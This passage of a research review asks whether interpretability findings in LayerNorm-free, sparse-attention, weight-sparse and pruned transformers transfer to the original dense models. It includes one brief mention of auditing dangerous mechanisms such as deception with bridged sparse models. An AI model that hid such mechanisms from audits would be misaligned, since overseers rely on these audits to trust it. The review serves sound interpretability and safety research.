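For example, if only two tokens are plausible and their logits differ by 4, the model gives the higher-scoring one a probability of 98.2%. If the neuron raises σ by a quarter, the gap shrinks to 3.2 and the probability falls to 96.1%. With FakeLN, the third step divides by the same constant as before, so the gap stays at 4 and the neuron has no effect.

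Baroni and colleagues looked for such neurons in the final MLP by using their weights alone:

score = ‖w‖ / LogitVar(w)

Here w is the vector that the neuron writes to the stream, and LogitVar measures how unevenly that vector affects the tokens in the vocabulary. A high score means that the neuron writes strongly but affects all tokens about equally. In GPT-2 medium, neurons 1083, 1108 and 3144 had the highest scores in the original, the control and the LayerNorm-free model.

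The researchers then mean-ablated these three neurons on 1,000 sequences from the filtered Pile. In the original model, ablating any one of them raised the loss. Ablating all three together lowered the entropy of the predictions, a measure of uncertainty, by more than 3%, but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the LayerNorm-free model, ablating them changed neither the entropy nor the loss.

A researcher who had only the LayerNorm-free model might expect the neurons to matter because their weights are large, but would probably dismiss them as leftovers from training because ablating them changes nothing. The researcher might also conclude that GPT-2 medium has no neurons in its last MLP for lowering its confidence, and overestimate how overconfident it is. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3.4 percentage points in the LayerNorm-free model and 1.9 in the original. Ablating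 the same neurons in the original would correct the mistake about the neurons, but the researcher would have little reason to try after a null result in the variant.

Comparing components would not have revealed the problem either. The three neurons matched perfectly, even though they did not keep their causal role after fine-tuning. The match is unsurprising because the variant started from the original's weights and was trained for only 500 more steps.

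Removing LayerNorm was not the only cause of the change. Ablating the neurons had a noticeably weaker effect in the control, which was fine-tuned but kept LayerNorm, than in the original. Fine-tuning alone therefore weakened the mechanism, and removing LayerNorm eliminated what was left. Baroni and colleagues suspect that their training settings caused the weakening, and they found that the range of directions that the output weights ignore had become slightly smaller.

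Disabling these neurons explains only part of what changed. Ablating the top three confidence neurons in the control for GPT-2 small lowered its entropy to the LayerNorm-free model's level, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06. Other parts of the model probably also relied on LayerNorm to keep their inputs in a predictable range.

Interpretability researchers often treat LayerNorm's scale as fixed when they analyse an ordinary model, which would make confidence neurons look inert even in the original. This also weakens Heimersheim's argument, based on the small increase in loss, that fixing the scale probably hides no important behaviour. Average loss is a poor way to detect the problem, because these neurons affect the model's certainty about thirty times as much as its loss.

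Baroni and colleagues suggest that researchers can study the LayerNorm-free models as proxies for the originals because their internals are similar, but warn that these proxies "should be used with caution as similarity is not exact". The confidence neurons suggest that researchers should be most cautious about mechanisms that work by changing σ. These mechanisms must fail when σ is constant, so researchers can predict their failure from the modification alone. It's harder to predict how the rest of the model will adapt during training.

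### Making attention sparse

Draye and colleagues kept LayerNorm and instead trained models to use fewer attention connections between tokens. Ordinary attention gives every earlier token some weight, however small, so information can travel along all of these connections. Penalising the weights would make them smaller without closing any connection completely. Draye and colleagues therefore added a gate to each one, which is either open (1) or closed (0):

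Aᵢⱼ = 1 with probability sigmoid(qᵢ·kⱼ), otherwise 0

output = [A ⊙ softmax(QKᵀ/√d)]V

Here qᵢ is the query at the current position, kⱼ is the key at an earlier one, and sigmoid turns their product into the probability that the gate opens. That probability is 95% for a product of 3 and 5% for −3. Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values for all positions, d is the length of a key vector, and ⊙ multiplies each attention weight by its gate. The queries and keys come from the existing model, so training can start from the original weights.

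Adding up the gates' probabilities gives the expected number of open connections, E|A|. Training minimises the total over all layers l, on the condition that the cross-entropy loss CE stays at or below a target τ:

minimise Σₗ E|Aₗ| subject to CE ≤ τ

In practice, the training alternates between adjusting the model's weights θ and a multiplier λ:

max over λ > 0, min over θ: Σₗ E|Aₗ| + λ(CE − τ)

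When the loss is below the target, λ falls and training puts more emphasis on closing connections. When the loss is above the target, λ rises and training focuses on prediction until the model recovers. This protects average performance, but the objective doesn't reward keeping the original circuits.

Draye and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 small and OLMo-7B. They set a target loss of 3.50 for GPT-2, which started at 3.48, and 2.29 for OLMo, which started at 2.25. Both ended within 0.01 of their targets. On average, 0.22% of GPT-2's attention connections and 0.44% of OLMo's remained active. For GPT-2, that is fewer than ten connections per head in a 64-token text.

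The circuits also became much smaller. In one test, GPT-2 had to continue a repeated string of letters. The researchers needed 61 heads in the original but only nine in the sparse model to account for 90% of the model's preference for the right letter. Each of those nine attended to a single earlier position at a fixed distance, as expected of heads that copy repeated text. On other tasks, including IOI, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5 to 97 times fewer attention edges.

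The count of 61 heads may overstate how complicated the original model is. Draye and colleagues ranked heads by the effect of patching each one separately, then added them in that order until they reached 90%. When several heads can do the same job, each may look unimportant on its own, so this method can miss a smaller circuit. Part of the reduction from 61 heads to nine could come from a difference in how well the ranking works in the two models.

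### Were the nine heads already doing the work?

The nine heads could be the core of the original model's mechanism, left after sparse training removed the rest, or a new, simpler mechanism that training built because the original incurred too large a penalty. Draye and colleagues say they never aimed to preserve the original circuit and expect the method to produce differences between the circuits. They conclude that sparse training partly reorganises the computation.

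They compared the most important heads in the two versions of GPT-2 on IOI and "greater than", but not on copying. About 40% to 50% were the same. How far this exceeds chance depends on how many heads they compared, which they do not state. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so if they compared the top ten, two random selections would share about 7% on average. If they compared the top 60, random selections would share about 42%.

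Ordinary fine-tuning often preserves more. At least 80% of the top heads were unchanged in both *Rewired or Gated?* and Gupta and Gupta's study. The tasks and methods differed, but the contrast suggests that training for sparse attention may disrupt circuits more than instruction tuning does. The amount of training may be one reason. Draye and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 1.2 million steps, or about 20 billion tokens at the stated batch size, while Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm from the same model with about 160 million tokens.

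The connections inside the heads matched even less well. Draye and colleagues compared each sparse head's active connections with the same number of top-weighted connections in the corresponding original head. About 5% to 10% were the same, versus 2% to 5% for randomly paired heads.

Attention sinks may account for some of this mismatch. In the original GPT-2, attention to the first token stays high in the later layers, so many of the strongest connections probably lead to that token. The sparse model gives it almost no attention from layer 5 onward. A sparse head can close all its gates and copy nothing, so it may no longer need a sink. If so, the comparison partly measures the loss of sinks and is weaker evidence about the connections that carry information for a task.

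Draye and colleagues also compared the models' features, using transcoders trained separately on each model. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", they traced how features related to "large" raise the logit for "small". Five heads carried 80% of this effect in the sparse model, compared with more than forty in the original. They note that their account of the sparse circuit agrees with earlier research on similar prompts, but they did not test whether those five heads play the same role in the original GPT-2.

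A more decisive experiment would test the nine copying heads directly in the original:

- Keep only those nine heads, mean-ablate the other 135, and measure how much of the preference for the right letter remains.
- Ablate only the nine and measure how much of the preference disappears.
- Run the original on a corrupted string and copy in the nine heads' outputs, first from its own clean run and then from the sparse model's, to see whether they have the same effect.

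If the nine heads alone preserved most of the preference in the original model, that model would already contain a compact mechanism that the ranking had obscured. If the original needed them but could not copy with them alone, they would be part of a wider circuit. If they did little in either test, the mechanism probably arose during sparse training. A small effect from ablating the nine heads would be ambiguous by itself, because other heads might take over, as they did when Wang and colleagues ablated GPT-2's name movers.

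The same tests should include a control trained for just as long without gates. In a separate experiment on long texts, Draye and colleagues fine-tuned a dense and a sparse version of a Llama model with one billion parameters. The two retrieved information almost equally well, scoring 91.8% and 91.9% on one test and 92.5% and 92.2% on another. The researchers didn't compare the two models' circuits, but a pair like this would help separate the effects of sparsity from those of further training.

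### When training bypasses a known mechanism

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, installed a known mechanism in a model and then checked whether the model still depended on it after training. With GPT-2's copying circuit, by contrast, nobody knows in advance which mechanism fine-tuning should preserve. The experiment gives direct evidence about changes made for legibility, although the mechanism was artificial.

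Somani started with a GPT-2-sized model that used modified attention and MLPs, and removed its LayerNorm, which increased the loss by only 0.0087. The model's task was to close a quotation with the same type of mark, single or double, that opened it. Somani replaced two attention heads with short programs that select positions by explicit rules, then fine-tuned the whole model to repair the damage. The fine-tuned model eventually answered all 1,280 test prompts correctly. But its answers stayed the same when Somani removed both programs, so it did not need the readable mechanism to perform the task.

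Most of the backup route around the programs existed before fine-tuning. When Somani ablated the two original heads in the model as it was before the programs were added, it still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly. Fine-tuning only extended the route to the remaining 24 prompts. Without this check, a researcher could easily have concluded that fine-tuning created the whole route.

A much smaller model, with about 8,000 parameters, did learn to bypass the programs during training. When Somani changed the training objective so that removing any of the installed heads would hurt performance, the computation moved to a later head. So installing a mechanism in a model doesn't ensure that the model will keep using it.

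Somani froze everything except the weights that carry information into and out of the programs. With the programs removed, the model gives exactly the same result before and after training, so training cannot have created a new bypass. The final circuit has three edges and answers all 1,280 prompts correctly. Its outline resembles a quote-closing circuit that Gao and colleagues found in a weight-sparse model. Somani does not claim that the original model contains such a circuit, and describes the verified object as "a calibrated artifact, not the unmodified model".

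Neither LayerNorm removal nor sparse-attention training freezes most of the model's weights. Freezing them would make the effects of these methods easier to trace, but might leave the model unable to adapt. Baroni and colleagues list fine-tuning with fewer trainable parameters as future work.

### Readable neurons and hidden features

Earlier attempts to make networks easier to read changed how they represent information. *Codebook Features* (2023) describes networks fine-tuned to build their activations from a few vectors chosen from a learned list. In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues changed the activation function in the MLPs to encourage each neuron to represent one thing. They trained their models from scratch, so there was no original model whose mechanisms could be preserved. Their results are indirect evidence on transfer, but they show how a legible model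 can mislead researchers.

Their function, SoLU, multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax weight:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

If one neuron is strongly active, it keeps nearly all its activity, so (4, 0, 0, 0) stays at about (4, 0, 0, 0). If a feature is spread evenly over four neurons, it shrinks, and (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). Training therefore favors giving important features their own neurons.

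SoLU alone made models perform like ordinary ones that were 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding another LayerNorm after SoLU. In blinded tests, they could find a plausible meaning for about 60% of neurons in the resulting models, compared with 35% in ordinary ones. In their largest model, the difference was much smaller (42% compared with 33%).

But the added LayerNorm also enlarges activity that SoLU has shrunk. A feature spread over many neurons can look negligible when researchers inspect the neurons, then regain its strength before the rest of the model uses it. Elhage and colleagues found signs of this in a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". After the LayerNorm, its weaker activity was much more likely to come from unrelated text. They suspected that many features important for prediction had become harder to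 find than in an ordinary model.

They later became more pessimistic about their measure of legibility too. It relied on the text that activated each neuron most strongly, and they found that a neuron with one clear meaning at high activity may still respond to other things at low activity. So even a correct description of every readable neuron in a variant could leave out features that the variant shares with the original.

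## Can a weight-sparse model stand in for a dense one?

Researchers can train a model from scratch with nearly all its weights at zero, then prune it to a circuit small enough to draw on a whiteboard. That circuit can fail to explain an ordinary dense model for two reasons. It may not accurately represent the sparse model it came from, and even an accurate account of the sparse model may not apply to the dense one.

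Researchers built these sparse models to be easier to interpret, but the evidence linking them to dense models is limited to two steering experiments, one failure that both kinds of model share, and a comparison of circuits that is hard to interpret. Only the steering experiments test a finding from a sparse model inside a dense one, and the other evidence is indirect. Tests have also shown that pruning can produce misleading circuits.

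### Training and pruning

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI released their method in November 2025 and published it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They trained small GPT-2-style transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. A model starts dense and reaches its final sparsity about halfway through training. In the sparsest models, roughly one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

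A neuron in a weight-sparse model can read from and write to only a few places, so training is less likely to spread one concept over many neurons. SAEs instead make features rarely active, but any feature may still interact with any other. Leo Gao, in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, argues that zero weights are a straightforward way to ensure that most features are not connected to each other.

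The researchers wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, the model must close a string with the right quotation mark. In another, it must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. They then looked for the smallest circuit for each task:

1. Attach an on-off switch to every node. Nodes here are very small: a single neuron, a single number in an attention head's vectors, or a single place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream.
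2. Mean-ablate any node whose switch is off, using its average over the training text.
3. Leave the model's weights alone and train only the switches, to lower the loss on the task while keeping few nodes on.
4. Keep the smallest set of nodes that reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.

The researchers also rescaled and shifted each pruned circuit's final logits to improve its calibration, and said it was unclear whether that was principled.

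At equal task loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. But sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's scattered zeros break up those blocks. The researchers also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

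Weight-sparse models are inefficient, so nobody is likely to deploy one at the frontier, and their value depends on what they reveal about other models. Gao and colleagues mainly hope for a fully interpretable model of about GPT-3's ability, which might help build a general theory of how such systems work. For that, sparse and dense models would have to share broad patterns but not match part by part. Explaining a particular dense model is more demanding, and they call their results on it preliminary. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) nonetheless lists extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models as one of two ways around the inefficiency.

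### The circuit for closing strings

Python accepts both 'hello' and "hello", but the closing mark must match the opening one. The sparse model's circuit for this has 12 nodes and nine edges:

1. At the opening mark, the first MLP produces two signals. A "quote detector" is positive for either kind of mark. A "quote type classifier" is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Near the end of the network, an attention head uses the quote detector as its key, so the last token attends to the opening mark. It uses the quote type classifier as its value, so it copies the type of mark to the last token, where the model predicts the match.

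Gao and colleagues mean-ablated every node outside the circuit, and the circuit still did the task. When they ablated the circuit and left everything else intact, performance collapsed. Their diagram simplifies the head's query to a constant, and holding the query constant across the whole training distribution raised the loss by only 0.000026 per token.

The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The diagram therefore explains how the model closes strings, but not everything these four parts do. Other circuits were messier. The one for tracking a variable's type has parts with 100 connections, and the researchers thought the circuit might be hard to understand without examples of the task.

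### Does the pruned circuit describe the sparse model?

Showing that a set of nodes is sufficient and necessary for a task doesn't establish how the full model performs it. The nodes may perform the task when everything else is frozen, and the model may fail without them, even though they do something different when the whole model is running. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing. This test replaces supposedly irrelevant nodes with their values on other, randomly chosen inputs rather than with one fixed average, and swaps values that the explanation treats as equivalent.

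Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories and mostly replicated the main result. All three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on two of the three tasks, and two of them did on the third. The circuits also looked interpretable, but several checks showed that they could misrepresent the model they came from.

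Drori began with a nonsensical version of a pronoun task. In the ordinary version, the model predicts the right pronoun, as in "when leo ran to the beach, he". Drori changed the targets to "is" for male names and "when" for female names, giving sentences such as "when rita went to the woods, when". Nothing in the stories would teach a model to write this, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got more than 95% of the examples right.

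Training the switches evidently teaches the model something new even though no weight changes, because some selection from thousands of nodes will do almost anything. Earlier research found that similar masks could make image networks with random weights perform well. The nonsense task is still a useful comparison, because the ordinary pronoun task needed only about ten nodes for a similar loss. A circuit probably reflects something already in the model if it is much smaller than its nonsense counterpart, but it may not if the two are about the same size.

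Even the circuit for the ordinary pronoun task omitted an important step. In the unpruned model, the last token attends strongly to the name through the circuit's one attention head. Pruning removed all of that head's query and key nodes, so in the circuit it attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because the remaining value nodes were strongly active on names and barely active elsewhere, so averaging over the sentence still picked out the name. A reader of the circuit alone would conclude that the model doesn't need to find the name, even though the full model does attend to it.

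Pruning could also change a node's meaning. In a circuit that Drori extracted for a simplified version of indirect object identification (IOI), one node had negative activity on female names, but in the unpruned model it had positive activity on male names. A node in another circuit distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. The node's own weights were the same in both models, but its inputs had changed because pruning had switched off many of the nodes that feed it. A researcher who labels nodes by watching the pruned model could therefore mislabel them in the full one.

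The most worrying result concerned new inputs. The simplified IOI task used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had different genders, so two rules gave the right answer:

- Use the pronoun that fits the first person.
- Use the pronoun that doesn't fit the second person.

The rules disagree when both people have the same gender. If Leo went to the shop and Alex urged someone, matching the first person's gender gives "him", while choosing the opposite of the second person's gives "her". The sparse model correctly completed 89% of the different-gender sentences and 81% of the same-gender ones, so it could not have been relying on the second person alone. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random settings and kept the 77 runs that reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right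 pronoun almost no probability on same-gender sentences, which means they implemented a rule that the model as a whole did not follow.

Friedman and colleagues found the same kind of error when they simplified attention in small models, but its direction was clearer here. An auditor who trusted one of these circuits would predict a failure that the sparse model does not have. Another run with the same settings could have led to the opposite prediction.

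### How LayerNorm helps a small circuit cheat

Drori traced part of the problem to the final LayerNorm, the last rescaling step before the logits. Suppose many nodes in the full model each push slightly towards "she", for a total of 20 units, and LayerNorm divides by 10. The logit gets a boost of 2. If we keep only a few of those nodes, which push by 2 units in total, and switch off most of the network, the final vector is much shorter and LayerNorm might divide it by 1. The boost is again 2, so nodes that supply a tenth of the original push appear to account for the whole effect.

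Gao and colleagues' models use RMSNorm, a similar normalization that also divides by the size of the vector, so they have the same loophole.

To close it, Drori recorded the scales from the full model's run and used them in the pruned one. In the example, the few remaining nodes would then contribute only 0.2. Circuits now had to be much larger to reach the same loss, which confirms that rescaling had made the small ones look better than they were. But they did not reliably become more faithful. Fixing the scales made circuits generalise better to same-gender sentences in the larger of two models, but worse in the smaller one. Drori tuned the pruning settings separately in each case, so luck in the tuning may explain some of the difference.

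A commenter on Drori's post, who had worked on a method for decomposing a network's weights, described another way pruning can produce a misleading circuit. It can remove nodes whose effects cancel. If one node raises the model's score for "she" by 3 and another lowers it by 3, removing both leaves the score unchanged, so neither appears in the circuit even though the model uses both.

The commenter proposes removing random subsets of the discarded nodes instead of all of them at once, or letting an adversary search for the subset whose removal does the most damage. A faithful circuit should still perform the task whichever subset is removed. In the example, removing just one of the two nodes would expose the problem. The adversary needs limits, or it will exploit noise to break even faithful circuits. In the commenter's own work, it had to choose a single subset for a whole batch of text.

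Drori cautions that the results show the pruning method is flawed but reveal little about whether training sparse models is a good idea. They also apply most directly to Drori's version of pruning, which set discarded nodes to zero instead of to their averages (mean ablation). Drori switched to zeroing early because it gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that mean ablation would have been more faithful. However, mean ablation would have required around 100 nodes just to match pronouns to names.

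The claim that sparse models have circuits 16 times smaller still needs rechecking, because it depends on pruning both kinds of model with a method that can find circuits the models don't use. Drori proposes finding a better measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

### A failure predicted from the circuit

One of Gao and colleagues' circuits passed a test that pruning alone could not have arranged. It decides whether a list in Python should end with one closing bracket or two, which depends on whether the list is inside another list. The circuit has three stages:

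1. The embedding of an opening bracket activates a "bracket detector".
2. An attention head spreads its attention almost evenly over the text so far, and so computes the detector's average. The model treats this average as the depth of nesting.
3. A second head compares the average with a threshold. If it is high enough, the model predicts two closing brackets.

An average is an odd way to count brackets, because it also depends on the length of the text. Suppose the detector is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 everywhere else, and the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a flat list has an average of 0.1 and a nested list has 0.2, so the model classifies both correctly. After 40 tokens, the nested list's average has fallen to 0.05, so the model wrongly treats it as flat.

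Gao and colleagues predicted this failure, which they call context dilution, and found it in the full sparse model. On long nested lists, the model closed only one bracket, and its errors varied with the strength of the depth signal. They also predicted the reverse error. When they put unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list, the model closed two brackets instead of one.

These predictions concern the unpruned model on inputs unlike those used to find the circuit, so they are much better evidence that the circuit describes the sparse model than the circuit's performance after pruning. Drori's same-gender sentences tested circuits in a similar way, and many of the circuits failed. The researchers also examined the bracket circuit more closely, spending about a day on each circuit they interpreted to remove unnecessary nodes and check their labels with activation patching.

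The researchers then tried the long lists on dense models of similar ability, and the dense models also failed. A mechanism found in a sparse model had led to a new and correct prediction about how dense models behave, without anyone examining the dense models' internals.

That doesn't establish that the dense models average a bracket detector, because longer lists could defeat other methods too. A dense model might look for the outermost bracket directly and attend to it less as more tokens compete for attention. Unmatched brackets in a comment would help distinguish these methods, since they should mislead a model that averages but might not mislead one that finds the right bracket. Better still, researchers could look in the dense model for a signal that shrinks in proportion to the length of the text, then strengthen it and see whether the second bracket returns.

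### Do sparse and dense models have the same circuits?

There are weak reasons to expect findings on a weight-sparse model to transfer to a dense one. Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models struggle with largely the same tokens. Their losses on individual tokens correlated about as strongly as those of two dense models trained from different seeds. But the match is only in behaviour, and some tokens are hard to predict by any method.

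The reasons for doubt are at least as strong. Draye and colleagues made sparse-attention models from GPT-2's own weights, and these kept only 40% to 50% of GPT-2's most important heads. A weight-sparse model trained from scratch doesn't even start from the dense model's weights.

Sheng and Fu compared the circuits of two models that predict steps in simple proofs, one dense and one with 75% of its weights at zero. They grouped the connections in each circuit by layer and type, listed the ten most important groups for each model, and divided the number of groups on both lists by the number on either. This overlap averaged 0.163 on problems that both models solved, compared with 0.155 for groups chosen at random in proportion to their scores.

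That seemingly clear negative result is weak evidence about whether the two models differ, because the overlap measure barely separates a repeated search from chance. When the researchers extracted a circuit twice from the same model, the overlap was 0.78 to 0.80. At 75% sparsity, random selections of the same size scored 0.75 to 0.77.

Counting shared heads was no more reliable, because the high overlap depended on the rule for breaking ties. In a separate analysis without ties, the overlap was 0.006, about the level expected by chance. Heads in separately trained models need not correspond by number anyway, so head 5 in one model might do what head 80 does in the other.

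At a coarser level, both models used attention in matched examples to select a position and copy information from it, and later MLPs then raised the logits for the right proof step. They did this with different components, and the same description fits many things that transformers do. Someone could use it to decide what kinds of circuit to look for in a dense model, but not which parts of the model to monitor.

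### Bridges

Gao and colleagues' answer to the problem of separate training is to train the sparse model to match a particular dense one. They place a bridge before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which translates the dense model's activity into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which translates it back. The sparse model learns to predict text as usual, but training adds three further terms to its loss. In these formulas, h is the activity before layer i, f is the encoder, g is the decoder, and y is the dense model's output:

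- Translation: Σᵢ [NMSE(fᵢ(hᵢ dense), hᵢ sparse) + NMSE(gᵢ(hᵢ sparse), hᵢ dense)]
- Dense to sparse: Σᵢ KL(y, output of the sparse model continuing from fᵢ(hᵢ dense))
- Sparse to dense: Σᵢ KL(y, output of the dense model continuing from gᵢ(hᵢ sparse))

NMSE is the squared error relative to the size of the target. KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they are identical. The first term makes the translations accurate. The other two terms apply when one model starts processing a text and the other model takes over partway through. They penalise any change from the dense model's usual predictions.

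This training requires much more than equal outputs. The sparse model has to be at a comparable stage of the computation before every layer, because a run may switch to the other model there. The models can still do different things within a layer, as long as the results can be translated between them. A model with four blocks has eight attention and MLP layers, which allows 2⁸ = 256 mixtures of sparse and dense layers, but training covers only a small fraction of them because each run switches models only once. Gao and colleagues would ideally train on every combination, and describe their version as a first approximation.

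### Two steering experiments

To test the bridges, the researchers changed one node in a sparse model and translated the change into the dense model. They measured how much the node's activity differed between two prompts, such as one with a single quotation mark and one with a double mark. They multiplied this difference by the bridge's vector for that node to get a direction in the dense model's activity, then added that direction at a strength between 0 (no change) and 1 (the full difference).

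Both experiments used the same dense model, which had four layers, but each used a different sparse model bridged to it.

The first experiment was on closing strings. The sparse model's circuit resembled the 12-node circuit described above, and the researchers chose a quote type classifier that feeds the last attention layer. They gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quote, then added the translated change towards a single quote. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply.

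The second experiment tested how the model ends a line. In Python, "while True" needs a colon, but "return True" ends the line. The researchers found a node feeding the last MLP that was strongly negative throughout lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except", all of which end in a colon. They gave the dense model code ending in "return True" and added the change towards "while True". The probability of a colon rose relative to that of a new line, but less steeply than in the string experiment. The researchers interpret this as a partial edit of the dense model's representation of the line.

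In both cases, a node found and labelled in a sparse model mapped to a direction in the dense model that had the expected effect. This is direct causal evidence that a feature transfers. Training the sparse model can't have created the direction, because the dense model already existed. The second result was weaker, perhaps because the dense model also stores the information elsewhere or because the bridge translated only part of it.

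The experiment provides much less evidence about circuits. The string circuit has 12 nodes, and only one had its counterpart tested. The result shows that a direction changes the answer, but not which parts of the dense model normally write to it, or whether a head finds the opening mark with a separate quote detector. Many different circuits would respond to the same change. Both changes also came late in the network, at the input to the last attention layer or the last MLP, where there is little computation left to compare.

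The researchers also hand-picked the nodes for their importance and clear meaning, so two successes don't show how often a typical node would transfer.

A test of the whole string circuit could use the same bridges:

- Translate the quote detector and remove that direction from the dense model. If the mechanism is the same, the last token should stop attending to the opening mark.
- Translate every node in the circuit, remove all the resulting directions at once, and check that the dense model can no longer match quotation marks but predicts other text as well as before.
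- Translate nodes from outside the circuit as a control. They should have little effect on the closing mark.
- Copy in the dense model's own activity from a string with the other mark, and compare the effect with that of the translated node. This would show how much of the dense model's information about the mark the node captures.

Later work on bridges has produced mostly code and models, with little evidence on whether circuits transfer. Drori published code for training bridges and trained sparse models with them, but didn't use them in any of the results. Another researcher trained *ss_bridges_d1024_f0.015625*, a sparse model on Hugging Face, with bridges to a small dense model of Drori's. The sparse model has two layers, and one in 64 of its weights is nonzero. Its description lists the training settings but no test of whether circuits transfer.

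Gao and colleagues suggest saving computation in safety work by training a bridged sparse model only on text about one important subject, such as deception or refusal. The sparse and dense models would then be trained to agree only on that text, so an audit would need to show that they still agree on the unusual inputs where a dangerous mechanism might matter most.

### How fine a match is possible?

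Sparse models differ most from dense ones at the level of single weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a short rule could describe when a given weight matters. They set the weight to zero and recorded which predictions changed most. A language model then read the passages where those predictions occurred and proposed up to 100 rules, written as short Python functions.

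The researchers tested each rule by measuring how much of the damage from removing a weight everywhere was undone by keeping it in only some places. A rule passed if keeping the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and keeping it only where the rule did not apply undid no more than 25%. The rule could cover at most half of the text, which excluded rules that succeed by applying almost everywhere. The table shows how many of the sampled nonzero weights had a rule that passed on new text.

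| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably over ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

An earlier version of the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reported 17% to 35% for the sparse models and 5% to 9% for the dense ones, in line with the middle column. The stricter test lowered all the figures but widened the relative gap between sparse and dense models. Most of the dense models' apparent successes had depended on the researchers' choice of text.

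In Gao and colleagues' model, one weight mattered at the words "import" and "from". A neuron that responded to numbers had nine nonzero input weights, which the rules assigned to numbers with one, two or three digits and to a few other cases. The rules cover when a weight matters but not what it computes, and most depend on only one or two tokens. Some weights that failed may have a clear function that such a rule can't express.

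A researcher can explain a useful share of a sparse model's weights one at a time, but a dense model has almost no weights that can be explained this way to compare them with. Any claim that transfers to the dense model will therefore have to be about features or algorithms, and will lose much of the detail that makes sparse circuits convincing.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, give some idea of how the two kinds of model could correspond. Their model has sparse activity instead of sparse weights, with only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP active at a time. They trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of these layers, then measured which neurons were active together. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the activity associated with a typical sparse neuron, while it took about 150 sparse neurons to account for the same share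 of a dense neuron's activity. One dense neuron was active for body parts, verbs after "they", expressions of time and the words that follow "together".

If ordinary models are similar, a sparse neuron's counterpart lies in a pattern across a group of dense neurons, which a bridge can find, rather than in a single neuron. But the evidence for this is indirect, because the dense layer learned from the sparse one. An ordinary dense model has no sparse teacher and may contain mechanisms that don't divide neatly into sparse parts. The dense layer also had to fit the work of eight sparse neurons into each of its own, which probably exaggerates the mixing. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in a much larger dense model have one main function, which suggests that the correspondence could sometimes be simpler.

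## Do pruned models keep the original's circuits and features?

Pruning a trained model seems a safer way to get a sparse model than training one from scratch, because the remaining weights start at their original values. The best evidence suggests that the original's circuits still matter after pruning. But pruning doesn't seem to make circuits smaller, and researchers have rarely checked whether a circuit found in a pruned model also exists in the original. Nearly all the evidence is indirect, because engineers developed these pruning methods to save memory and computation.

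### How pruning works

Magnitude pruning, the simplest method, sets the weights closest to zero to exactly zero. Wanda, a more recent method, also considers how active each weight's input usually is. Its score for the weight from input j to output i is:

score = |Wᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖

Here ‖Xⱼ‖ is the overall size of input j across a small sample of text or images. A weight of 0.5 on an input of size 1 scores 0.5, while a weight of 0.1 on an input of size 20 scores 2. Magnitude pruning would remove the 0.1 weight first, but Wanda would keep it longer. Wanda compares only weights that feed the same output, so every output loses the same share of its weights.

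Both methods can remove individual weights and leave every node in place, so it is easy to match nodes between the pruned model and the original. Heavy pruning usually lowers accuracy, so engineers often train the surviving weights further while holding the removed ones at zero. They either fine-tune on labelled data or use distillation, with the original as the teacher. To compare such a model fairly with the original, researchers also need a control that was fine-tuned but not pruned.

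### An early test on image networks

In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) asked whether pruning makes an image classifier easier or harder to interpret. They repeatedly removed 20% of a ResNet-50's remaining weights, reset the rest to their values from early in training, and retrained the network. They counted a unit as interpretable if the image regions where it was most active overlapped enough with regions that people had labelled with a concept, such as an object or a texture.

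The number of interpretable units stayed about the same until only 16.8% of the weights remained and then fell along with accuracy. Pruning did not make the network more interpretable, so the removed weights were apparently not hiding a simpler structure.

Many units also kept their meaning. After Frankle and Bau pruned 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still responded to the same concept, so roughly 55% of the original labels still held. It's unclear how much of the loss came from pruning, because they did not report the same figures for an unpruned network retrained from the same early weights. They also examined only individual units, not circuits.

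### Comparing circuits fairly

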